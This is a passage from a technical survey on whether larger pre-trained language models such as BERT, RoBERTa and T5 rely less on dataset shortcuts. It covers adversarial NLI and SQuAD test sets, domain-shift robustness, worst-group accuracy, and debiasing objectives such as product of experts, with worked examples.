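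But ELECTRA-large is also nearly 7 points better on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions. It removes 41% of the base model's errors there and 38% of its errors on the misleading questions in ALSQA, so the overall gap narrows by only about one point. On HANS, by contrast, a larger model can do much better without much change on the development set. Longer training also helped a lot on HANS, but here five more epochs add only one point on the unanswerable questions at either size.

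### Three rounds of examples written to fool a model

Nie and colleagues collected ANLI in three rounds, each against a stronger opponent:

- **Round 1.** The opponent was BERT-large. Writers worked from short Wikipedia passages and had five tries at each.
- **Round 2.** The opponent was RoBERTa, which also trained on FEVER and the data from the first round. Nie and colleagues trained several copies with different random seeds and picked one at random for each try, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. Writers now had ten tries.
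- **Round 3.** RoBERTa also trained on the second round's data. The passages now included news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia.

The opposing models were harder to fool after the first round. In that round, 18% of the hypotheses led to a confirmed error, compared with 8% in the second and 9% in the third.

The next table gives accuracy on each round's test set, where guessing would score 33%. "All data" means SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and the training examples from all three rounds. Nie and colleagues state model size only for BERT, but the MNLI scores of XLNet and RoBERTa match those of the large versions.

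| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| BERT-large | All data | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | All data | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | All data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa | All data, hypotheses only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

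The last row is a reason to be careful with small differences in the second and third rounds. This RoBERTa model was trained and tested without the premises, so it couldn't do the task properly, yet it came within three points of the full model in both rounds. The models seem to have learned mostly from clues in how people phrase hypotheses, the kind of shortcut that challenge sets are supposed to rule out.

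### Is ANLI unfair to the models it targeted?

Data collected against one model should be hardest for that model, and perhaps for similar models. The ANLI scores support both parts of this objection. When BERT and RoBERTa are trained only on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa scores four points higher than BERT on MNLI, but 3.5 points lower in ANLI's second round and 6.7 points lower in the third. In those two rounds, writers were trying to fool other RoBERTa models, which scored even lower, at 19.3% and 20.4%. The RoBERTa model in the comparison had different fine-tuning data from those models, so it probably shares weaknesses with them that come from pre-training. BERT was also below chance in these rounds, so the writers must have found some things that are hard for both families.

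Training on ANLI removes much of this disadvantage. When all the models are trained on all the data, only XLNet beats RoBERTa on the rounds collected against it. RoBERTa scores about a point higher than BERT in both rounds, a difference well within sampling error on about 1,000 examples. Nie and colleagues write that BERT and XLNet both outperform RoBERTa on these rounds, but for BERT they compare a model trained on all three rounds with a RoBERTa model trained on two.

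Aspillaga and colleagues measured the same effect more directly on SQuAD. They ran AddSent against several models, then tested each large model on the sentences chosen to make the other models answer incorrectly.

| Model tested | Sentences chosen to fool it | Sentences chosen to fool other models |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 55.9 | 60.8 to 62.8 |
| XLNet-large | 61.6 | 62.8 to 64.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 61.5 | 66.0 to 68.0 |

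BERT-large and RoBERTa-large each lose at least four extra points on sentences chosen to fool them. Being related to the target matters much less than being the target, since BERT-large scored 60.8% on sentences chosen to fool BERT-base and 60.9% on those chosen to fool RoBERTa-large. The effect on relatives may be stronger in ANLI because people wrote the examples and could learn what kinds of sentence confuse RoBERTa, whereas AddSent only picks from a short list.

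Attacks that search more freely are even more specific to the model they target. AddAny builds a string of words, often meaningless, by repeatedly swapping in whichever word most lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. It cut BiDAF to 4.8%, but BERT-large scored 72.2% on the same strings. A fair comparison of two model sizes therefore needs examples selected against neither, or a separate attack on each.

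### What ANLI shows about size

The original experiments included no base models, so they can't show whether BERT-large or RoBERTa-large improved on its smaller version. Later results suggest that much larger models do better. Gupta and colleagues' best scores without any ANLI training were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% on the three rounds, close to XLNet's scores after training on about 163,000 ANLI examples. Alongside these scores, they report an in-distribution accuracy of about 92%, which matches that of T5-11B fine-tuned on SNLI.

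T5-11B is far larger than XLNet-large, but its pre-training also included labeled tasks and the test examples weren't written to fool it, so these scores can't isolate the effect of size. The gap also remained large, at 26 points in the first round and more than 40 in the third.

ANLI can also be used as extra training data, and on some tests this helped more than using a larger model. Adding it to RoBERTa's training data raised accuracy on the numerical reasoning stress test from 62.1% to 80.6%. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, RoBERTa-large scored about 9 points higher than RoBERTa-base on that test. Neither adding ANLI nor using a larger model helped RoBERTa on the word overlap stress test.

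Aspillaga and colleagues found a possible reason for the odd results on the word overlap stress test, which adds "and true is true" to the end of each hypothesis to reduce its word overlap with the premise. One copy of the phrase cut XLNet's accuracy from 89% to 71%, but accuracy returned almost to its original level as more copies were added, up to five. If the model were relying on overlap, each copy should have lowered accuracy further. The test probably measures something else, such as how a model handles one unexpected clause, so RoBERTa-large's failure to improve on it is weak evidence about shortcuts.

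### Reviews, news and other new text

Many out-of-distribution tests keep the task the same and change only the source of the text, rather than targeting a shortcut. This is closer to what happens when a company trains a model on one kind of document and uses it on another.

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested this on seven datasets. The table shows ten of their comparisons. The first two use film reviews: SST-2 has short snippets by critics, and IMDb has full-length reviews by the public. The next two test reading comprehension on news articles, and the two after that test inference between parts of MNLI. In the last four, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and the score is the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. A negative gap means the model did better on the new text.

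| Trained on → tested on | BERT-base score | BERT-large score | RoBERTa-large score | BERT-base gap | BERT-large gap | RoBERTa-large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 91.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| CNN → Daily Mail | 46.7 | 59.8 | 72.2 | 6.6 | 7.4 | −0.7 |
| Daily Mail → CNN | 51.8 | 65.5 | 73.0 | −3.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
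| Telephone → letters | 82.3 | 85.1 | 90.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Telephone → face-to-face | 80.8 | 83.2 | 89.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Image captions → video captions | 89.5 | 90.5 | 94.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| Video captions → image captions | 85.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Headlines → news sentences | 69.9 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 17.1 | 24.7 | 15.8 |
| News sentences → headlines | 73.0 | 71.7 | 83.9 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 2.9 |

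BERT-large scores higher than BERT-base on the new text in eight of the ten comparisons, so it is usually the better choice. But the gap between its scores on the original and new text is smaller than BERT-base's in only two, and in both of those the new text was easier for both models. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on restaurant reviews of one cuisine and tested them on another, the average score fell by less than one point at either size. They also found no benefit from larger versions of ALBERT.

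RoBERTa-large has a smaller gap than BERT-large in eight of the ten comparisons, although the two are about the same size. Hendrycks and colleagues think the main reason is that RoBERTa was pre-trained on more, and more varied, text. The models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it still suggests that pre-training matters more than size here.

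Making a model smaller can still reduce its robustness. DistilBERT, a compressed model trained to imitate BERT, lost 10.2 points when the text came from the Daily Mail instead of CNN, compared with 6.6 for BERT-base, though it did well on the restaurant reviews.

A model could also be useful on unfamiliar text if its confidence were at least lower there. Hendrycks and colleagues set the confidence threshold of film-review classifiers to flag 95% of texts from unrelated datasets. BERT-base then wrongly flagged 33% of ordinary film reviews, BERT-large 31% and RoBERTa-large 43%. BERT's size again made little difference, and RoBERTa's advantage disappeared.

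### Question answering beyond Wikipedia

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* repeated the original SQuAD procedure on newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, with passages of similar length and nearly identical crowdworker instructions. It then tested more than 100 models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. For a human baseline, the researchers themselves answered about 1,000 questions from each source.

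| New source | Average loss, models (F1) | Loss, people (F1) | Gain per extra point on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The human scores show that the Amazon questions aren't much harder in themselves. The last column is the slope of the trend line through all the models. If a larger model gains three points on SQuAD, its gap on the Amazon questions should shrink by about one point, even if its effective robustness doesn't improve. The line explains 89% of the variation between models on Amazon and 97% on the New York Times.

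That experiment didn't separate size from other differences between models. Awadalla and colleagues did, using 15 other question-answering datasets with material such as trivia, medical articles and school science. Within the BERT and GPT-2 families, whose members share their pre-training data, they found no strong correlation between the number of parameters and effective robustness. Models with different architectures followed the same trend between SQuAD scores and scores on the other datasets when fine-tuned in the standard way. A larger fine-tuned model tends to do better on new datasets by about as much as its higher SQuAD score predicts.

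How researchers adapted a model to the task mattered more than its size. Models given only an instruction, or a few worked examples in the prompt (in-context learning), with no change to their weights, scored well above the trend. The best of them matched the best fine-tuned model on the other datasets despite scoring more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. When GPT models were fine-tuned on SQuAD examples, their effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

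Part of this advantage follows from how the gap is defined. A model that has never trained on SQuAD would not be expected to do better on it than on other datasets, so its gap will be small. The best prompted model did no better on new data than the best fine-tuned one, and it did worse on SQuAD. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning makes a model specialize in the quirks of one dataset, and that a larger model that needs no fine-tuning could avoid this.

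Training only a small share of the parameters, for example with adapters, did not noticeably change effective robustness on these datasets, but adapters had lowered the scores of large models on HANS. The fine-tuning method can therefore affect results on a challenge set without affecting robustness to ordinary changes in the kind of text.

### Which gaps remain for models with billions of parameters?

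Gupta and colleagues found 14 pairs of training and test sets on which at least one fine-tuned model scored over 90% and lost no more than 3 points on the new data. The clearest example is film reviews, where T5-11B lost only 0.7 points from SST-2 to IMDb. BERT-large had lost 5.3 points on the same pair in experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues. However, a small model was enough for most of the 14 pairs. The much smaller DeBERTa-v3-base, for example, lost just 0.3 points from IMDb to SST-2. Gupta and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using these pairs to study robustness.

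In reading comprehension, however, even the SQuAD-trained model with the smallest gap on each new dataset lost 25 points on questions about CNN articles and 26 on questions from real Google searches. No reading comprehension model had both an F1 above 90 and a similar score on new data.

A poor model can also have the smallest gap. On one dataset, the "most robust" model was the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which lost only 1.3 points because its SQuAD score was already low, at 76.

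They also used contrast sets, which are small groups of nearly identical examples with different correct answers. A model is consistent on a group only if it gets every example right, so a shortcut that ignores the small change will fail. The consistency of Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, was much lower than its accuracy on the original examples. Some of this gap is expected, because a model that gets 80% of examples right, with independent errors, would get every example in a group of four right only 41% of the time.

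Flan-T5-11B had higher standard scores than the models from 2020 on almost every dataset. Its consistency was also much higher on some datasets, but on BoolQ (yes/no questions) and DROP (reading comprehension), consistency improved less than the standard scores did. LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2 were less consistent on average than Flan-T5-11B.

Automatic attacks change words or characters until a model changes its answer, but many of their apparent successes are misleading. By the usual measure, which assumes that the edits leave the correct answer unchanged, an attack called TextFooler succeeded on 94.9% of the MNLI examples that GPT-2 XL had answered correctly. Using GPT-4 as a judge, Gupta and colleagues found that three of the five attacks they tested changed the correct answer about 40% of the time. When they counted only attacks that preserved the correct answer and escaped a detector, TextFooler's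 success rate fell to 6%.

That figure is probably too favorable to GPT-2 XL, because the detector was trained on TextFooler's own edits. GPT-4's judgments were also wrong 10% to 20% of the time. Even so, a high attack success rate is weak evidence that a large model is fragile unless someone has checked the altered examples.

### Where does size narrow the gap?

The next table shows the share of the base model's errors that the large model removes on each test, using results from Tu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues (for XLNet), Bandel and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues.

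| Harder or new test | Model | Errors removed on standard test | Errors removed on harder or new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | BERT | 11% | 24% |
| HANS | XLNet | 20% | 28% |
| HANS | RoBERTa | 13% | 12% |
| PAWS-QQP | BERT | 5% | 6% |
| ALSQA, unanswerable questions | ELECTRA | 41% | 38% |
| Daily Mail articles | BERT | 30% | 25% |
| CNN articles | BERT | 25% | 28% |
| Letters (MNLI) | BERT | 14% | 16% |
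| IMDb reviews | BERT | 21% | 6% |
| SST-2 reviews | BERT | 13% | 8% |

HANS is the only test here on which a larger model clearly removes a greater share of errors than on standard data, and this holds for BERT and XLNet but not for RoBERTa. On news articles, letters and misleading SQuAD questions, a larger model removes a similar share of errors to the share it removes on standard data. On film reviews, BERT-large improves more on the familiar kind of review than on the new kind. A good result on HANS is therefore a poor guide to how much a larger model will help on text from other sources.

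## Why does a larger model rely less on shortcuts?

The best-supported explanation is that a larger pre-trained model learns more from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. Size therefore helps most when the training data contain enough of these examples and they follow a pattern that is easy to learn. Otherwise, a larger model can rely on a shortcut as much as a smaller one, or more.

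### Learning from counterexamples

Tu and colleagues argue that pre-trained models do better on HANS and PAWS because they generalize better from the few similar examples in the standard training sets. These examples include the 727 counterexamples in MNLI and 247 pairs of questions in QQP that use the same words but differ in meaning. In their account, pre-training doesn't help with patterns that the fine-tuning data lack, despite the amount of text the models have read.

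Counterexamples aren't enough without pre-training. BERT-base scored 49.9% on HANS when Tu and colleagues trained it on MNLI from random starting weights, compared with 62.5% from the pre-trained weights.

To test whether the counterexamples are necessary, they ranked MNLI's neutral and contradictory pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They then removed pairs from the top of the ranking and fine-tuned the models on the rest. The more pairs they removed, the lower every model scored on HANS. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most of the pre-trained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pre-training. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower the scores. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others, which is the only sign in this experiment that a larger model needs fewer counterexamples.

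However, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, or 35 times the 727 with complete overlap. The models probably learn from pairs with partial overlap too. Removing so many pairs also makes overlap a better predictor of entailment in the remaining data, so the experiment can't show how much the 727 clearest counterexamples alone contribute.

On the paraphrase test PAWS-QQP, BERT-base scored 36.1% after training on QQP alone and 45.9% after training on QQP together with several related datasets. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples from QQP, less than 0.1% of its training pairs, the score fell from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Most of the benefit of the extra datasets therefore depended on a few counterexamples in QQP itself.

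The counterexamples in MNLI may also explain why models do better on some parts of HANS than on others. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are for the general lexical overlap heuristic, which leaves about 110 for the subsequence and constituent heuristics. BERT-base scored 75.8% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, but 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part.

Tu and colleagues also found direct evidence that minority examples take longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on all held-out MNLI pairs stopped rising around the fifth epoch, but its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on the minority pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

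### Why PAWS improves less

Tu and colleagues suggest that QQP's 247 counterexamples help less on PAWS because the pattern is harder to learn. They fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from HANS or from PAWS-QQP and tested them on other examples from the same set. Every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose slowly, and the models struggled to reach 90% even with all the training examples.

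PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar. One PAWS pair consists of "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the same question with "poor" and "rich" swapped. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base were less accurate on PAWS-QQP when sentences were longer and their parse trees deeper.

The comparison probably exaggerates how easy HANS is. Because HANS is built from templates, a random split puts sentences from the same templates in both the training and test data. A model can score 100% by learning the templates rather than a rule that would work on other sentences. Still, if 12,000 PAWS examples are barely enough for 90% accuracy, a few hundred in QQP are unlikely to be enough for a model of any size tested.

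Much larger models also pick up accidental patterns in their fine-tuning data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares three versions of Tülu 3, a family of chat models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three used the same data for supervised fine-tuning, and all three learned, for example, to give shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but there was no clear trend with size. This fits the idea that size can't replace missing counterexamples, but the comparison doesn't test it directly because it didn't vary the number of counterexamples.

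### Does the advantage start in pre-training?

A larger model might learn more from rare examples because it has more parameters to adjust during fine-tuning, or because pre-training has already made it better at handling unusual text. Bandel and colleagues, who tested models before any fine-tuning, favor the second explanation.

The researchers took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training and ranked them by the average probability that three GPT-2 models assigned them. They then hid one word at a time in the most probable and least probable fifths of the sentences and measured how well BERT and RoBERTa predicted it. The measure is perplexity, which has a minimum of 1 and is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct words.

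| Models compared | Perplexity, probable sentences | Change | Perplexity, improbable sentences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base → large | 2.5 → 2.4 | −4% | 11.2 → 9.5 | −15% |
| RoBERTa-base → large | 2.4 → 2.2 | −8% | 14.1 → 9.4 | −33% |

The larger models are better mainly on improbable sentences. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorize more, which helps them learn many rare kinds of sentence and, later, learn from rare examples in fine-tuning.

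Part of the contrast comes from using perplexity, which grows exponentially with a model's average loss per word, so the same proportional drop in loss looks bigger when perplexity is high. Converted to losses, the reductions are roughly 5% on probable and 7% on improbable sentences for BERT, and 10% and 15% for RoBERTa. The larger models still improve more on improbable sentences, but the difference is much smaller than it is in perplexity. For BERT it is also uncertain, because a perplexity change from 2.5 to 2.4 is barely larger than the rounding.

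This pattern is weaker in smaller versions of BERT. From BERT-tiny to BERT-mini, perplexity fell by 60% on probable sentences and 58% on improbable ones. The experiment also doesn't show that the models that gain most on improbable sentences in pre-training are the ones that learn most from minority examples in fine-tuning. It makes it plausible that the effect originates in pre-training, but comparisons of models with and without pre-training at several sizes provide stronger evidence.

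### Larger models that do worse on minority groups

In image classification, larger models can rely more on shortcuts. Researchers in that field often divide a dataset into groups by label and by whether the shortcut feature is present, then report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. This worst-group accuracy can be low even when average accuracy is high.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied two datasets with such shortcuts. In CelebA, a model decides whether a celebrity is blond, and fewer than 1% of the training photos show blond men, so being male is a strong clue for "not blond". In Waterbirds, a model distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually indicates which type of bird is shown.

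One study trained models of increasing size with a reweighted objective, which gives each group equal weight however few examples it has. On CelebA, the smallest model got 25.6% of its worst group wrong, while models large enough to fit every training example got more than 60% wrong. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data. Average error fell with size on both datasets.

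One explanation is that large models can memorize exceptions. A small model can't fit the heavily weighted minority examples if it follows the shortcut, so it has to learn a rule that works for every group. An overparameterized model, which has more capacity than it needs, can follow the shortcut for most examples and memorize the rest.

Sagawa and colleagues worked this out for a linear classifier with a shortcut feature, a noisier "core" feature that reflects the true label, and many random features that it can use for memorizing. Among the solutions that fit all the training data, training favors the one with the smallest weights. If $n$ is the number of training examples, $n_{\min}$ the number that contradict the shortcut and $\sigma^2$ the size of the random features, the squared size of the weights satisfies

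$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le a + b\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge c\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2}$$

for positive constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorize only the $n_{\min}$ exceptions. One that uses only the core feature has to memorize a fixed share of all $n$ examples, because that feature is noisy. When exceptions are rare, the shortcut therefore needs smaller weights. Reweighting doesn't help in this setting, because once a model can fit every example, giving some of them more weight leads to the same solution.

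If this explanation is right, larger models should do well when the groups are equal in size, and they did. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded training photos until every group in CelebA was as small as the smallest, a large model misclassified only 15.1% of the photos in the group where it did worst, despite training on 3.4% of the data.

### Why larger language models can still do better

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested whether the problem also arises with ordinary training, which minimizes average loss without reweighting. In MNLI, one of their datasets, the shortcut was to predict contradiction when the hypothesis contained a negation word. The worst group was entailed pairs with a negation word, which made up 1,483 of 205,357 training examples. They varied the depth of BERT from 2 to 12 layers and, separately, its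 width.

Worst-group accuracy on MNLI rose with size for pre-trained models but stayed about the same for models that started from random weights. Larger models did not do clearly worse in any of the image or text experiments.

These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also tried ordinary training and found high worst-group error at every model size, always above 50% on CelebA. The smaller models did better only when reweighting pushed them away from the shortcut, while the larger ones could satisfy the reweighted objective and still use it. Ordinary training does little to steer even a small model away from a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for regression models that relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on in-distribution data.

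Pre-training is the other important difference. The CelebA models were not pre-trained. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used a pre-trained image network but kept it fixed and enlarged only the classifier on top, so the larger models could memorize more but had no better representation of images. A larger pre-trained BERT has both more capacity and a better representation of language. In terms of the linear example, pre-training may make the core feature less noisy, so a model that uses it has fewer examples to memorize. This would explain why size helped only the pre-trained BERT models, but none of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

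LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the balance of labels also matters. They fine-tuned BERT models with 4.4 million to 109 million parameters on MNLI, whose three labels are equally common, and on CivilComments, where non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Experiment | Pre-trained | Training | Effect of size on worst-group accuracy |
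|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | No | Groups reweighted | Much worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | No | Ordinary | Poor at every size |
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | No | Groups cut to equal size | Better |
| Pham and colleagues, MNLI | No | Ordinary | Little change |
| Pham and colleagues, MNLI | Yes | Ordinary | Better |
| LaBonte and colleagues, MNLI | Yes | Ordinary | Better |
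| LaBonte and colleagues, CivilComments | Yes | Labels unbalanced, or balanced by an unsuitable method | No better, or worse |

LaBonte and colleagues think the gains on MNLI came partly because BERT didn't fit all the training examples at any size, and so couldn't memorize all the exceptions. That can't be the whole explanation, because in experiments by Tu and colleagues, BERT-base eventually fitted the minority examples almost perfectly and its accuracy on similar held-out pairs didn't fall. Pre-trained models can apparently memorize exceptions and still learn something general from them.

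The largest BERT in both sets of MNLI experiments was only the size of BERT-base. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to BERT-large, which raised worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 70.6%. BERT-large thus removed 13% of those errors, close to the 11% it removed on MNLI as a whole in experiments by Tu and colleagues. So size seems to help with the negation shortcut about as much as it does in general.

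They also retrained only the final layer of each model on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. BERT-base then reached 73.8%, higher than BERT-large with ordinary training, while the retrained BERT-large reached 76.6%. The base model had already learned much of what it needed to avoid the shortcut, but its final layer gave the shortcut too much weight. Retraining that layer reduced the larger model's lead from 4.5 points to 2.8, so part of its advantage may come from using what it has learned more effectively.

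### Better on average, but not on every example

A larger model can do better on a group of examples overall but worse on some of them. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) looked for individual examples on which larger BERT models do worse.

A simple comparison between two models would be misleading, because the random seed used in fine-tuning also affects which examples a model gets right. On MNLI, BERT-large was wrong on 4.5% of the examples that BERT-base got right, and right on 7% that BERT-base got wrong. But two copies of BERT-base fine-tuned with different seeds also disagree on about 8% of examples, despite almost identical overall accuracy.

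To reduce this noise, Zhong and colleagues pre-trained ten copies of each of five sizes of BERT and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 50 models per size. For each example, they calculated the share of those models that answered correctly. They then estimated how many of the apparent declines were due to chance. For this they formed two mixed groups, each with five small and five large pre-trained models, so that any difference between the groups had to be random. The true share of examples on which the larger size is worse satisfies

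$$\text{share made worse} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(t) - D_{\text{mixed}}(t)\big]$$

where $D(t)$ is the share of examples on which measured accuracy falls by at least $t$ from the small to the large size, and $D_{\text{mixed}}(t)$ is the same share for the two mixed groups.

BERT-large was less accurate than BERT-mini, a four-layer model, by at least 40 percentage points on 4.2% of MNLI examples. The mixed groups showed differences that large on 0.3% of examples. Subtracting that figure means BERT-large is worse on at least 3.9% of examples, although its overall accuracy is about 10 points higher. Across MNLI, QQP and the film-review dataset SST-2, this minimum share ranged from 1% to 4%.

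The lower bound on MNLI was 1.2% between BERT-base and BERT-large, while the overall gain was about 2 points. A standard correction for testing many examples at once gave a bound of 1.9% for BERT-mini against BERT-large but zero for BERT-base against BERT-large, so the evidence for that pair depends on the new method, which is better at detecting small effects.

Wrong labels explain some of the declines. Among MNLI examples that BERT-mini almost always got right and BERT-large almost always got wrong, 66% of the labels were judged correct in a manual check, compared with 86% for other examples. On a mislabeled example, the larger model may be marked wrong for a better answer. But there were still too many correctly labeled examples to be due to chance, and Zhong and colleagues found no obvious pattern in them, so it is unknown whether BERT-large does worse on them because it relies more on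 some shortcut or for unrelated reasons.

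## How do debiasing methods work?

If larger models do better because they learn more from counterexamples, researchers could also try to make a model learn more from them directly. Most debiasing methods do this by making the model learn less from examples that can be classified correctly using the shortcut. On BERT-base, they usually raise accuracy on HANS from about 62% to between 64% and 71%, but lower accuracy on MNLI by up to four points.

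### The common recipe

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias model, a weak classifier that can use only the shortcut. They then train the main model with an objective that takes the bias model's predictions into account. At test time they use the main model alone.

Their bias model for word overlap is a linear classifier that takes five features as input, not the sentences themselves. These features include whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and what share of the words overlap. For shortcuts in the hypothesis, such as negation words, the usual bias model takes only the hypothesis as input.

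He, Zha and Wang (2019) point out in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* that deleting the shortcut from the input would often destroy the meaning of the sentence. For example, a model needs the word "not" to understand a hypothesis that contains it. The word is a problem only because it predicts contradiction better in the training data than elsewhere.

Both groups train the bias model first and then freeze it. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trains the two models together, but prevents the bias model's loss from changing any parameters they share.

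### The objectives

For one training example, let $p_k$ be the main model's probability for label $k$, $b_k$ the bias model's probability, and $y$ the correct label. Ordinary training minimizes $-\log p_y$.

**Example reweighting** multiplies this loss by the probability that the bias model gives to the wrong labels:

$$L = -(1-b_y)\log p_y$$

**Debiased focal loss**, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, adds an exponent that controls how sharply the weight falls:

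$$L = -(1-b_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

They use $\gamma = 2$ by default. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives example reweighting, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training.

**Product of experts** combines the two models' predictions and applies the loss to the result, while updating only the main model:

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b), \qquad L = -\log q_y$$

This is the same as multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the products to sum to 1. Clark and colleagues justify it with Bayes' rule. Suppose that, once the label is known, the shortcut features and the rest of the example are independent. Then

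$$P(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P(y \mid \text{rest})\,\frac{P(y \mid \text{shortcut})}{P(y)}$$

The three MNLI labels are about equally common, so $P(y)$ makes no difference. Since the bias model already supplies the shortcut factor, training should push the main model towards supplying the other factor.

**Learned-mixin**, also from Clark and colleagues, lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias model on each example:

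$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + g(x)\log b), \qquad g(x) = \log(1+e^{w\cdot h})$$

Here $h$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a learned vector. The formula keeps $g(x)$ positive, so the model can't reverse the bias model's predictions.

**Confidence regularization**, from *Mind the Trade-off*, changes the target instead of the weight. A teacher model, identical in design to the main model, first trains on the data in the ordinary way. The main model then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities $t$, after the following formula has flattened them:

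$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b_y}}, \qquad L = -\sum_k s_k \log p_k$$

The target becomes uniform if the bias model is certain of the correct label, and the teacher's output stays unchanged if the bias model gives that label no probability.

### A worked example

The premise "The actor was paid by the doctor" entails the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not, and an MNLI annotator might label that pair neutral. Both premises contain the same words, so a bias model that measures only word overlap makes the same prediction for both pairs. Suppose it gives 90% to entailment and 5% to each of the other labels, while the main model, early in training, gives 50% to entailment, 30% to neutral and 20% to contradiction.

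Under product of experts, the products are 0.45, 0.015 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.475, gives combined probabilities of 94.7%, 3.2% and 2.1%. The gradient on each label's score is that label's combined probability, minus 1 if the label is correct. Training therefore raises the correct label's score in proportion to $1-q_y$, compared with $1-p_y$ in ordinary training.

| Objective | Push when the shortcut is right (entailment) | Push when the shortcut is wrong (neutral) |
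|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| Example reweighting | 0.050 | 0.665 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.005 | 0.632 |
| Product of experts | 0.053 | 0.968 |

All three debiasing objectives nearly eliminate what the model learns from the entailed pair, but only product of experts makes it learn more from the counterexample than ordinary training does. This increase persists even after the main model favors the correct label. If the main model later gives the counterexample's correct label 90% and the other two 5% each, the push toward the correct label is only 0.10 in ordinary training but still 0.51 with product of experts, because the main model has to outweigh the bias model's confident mistake.

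Both He et al. and Karimi Mahabadi et al. show two extreme cases of the same formula. The gradient is zero when the bias model is certain and correct, so the example does not change the main model. When the bias model gives every label the same probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

Confidence regularization treats the entailed pair differently. If the teacher assigns the three labels probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the flattened target is about 38%, 32% and 29%. The main model's 50% for entailment is above its target, so training pushes it down. The model still learns which label is most likely, but predicts it with less confidence.

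### Where each objective can fail

Clark and colleagues tested their objectives on copies of MNLI with an artificial shortcut. The shortcut was a token at the start of each hypothesis that helped predict the label in training but was random in the test data. The main model was an older recurrent network, not BERT.

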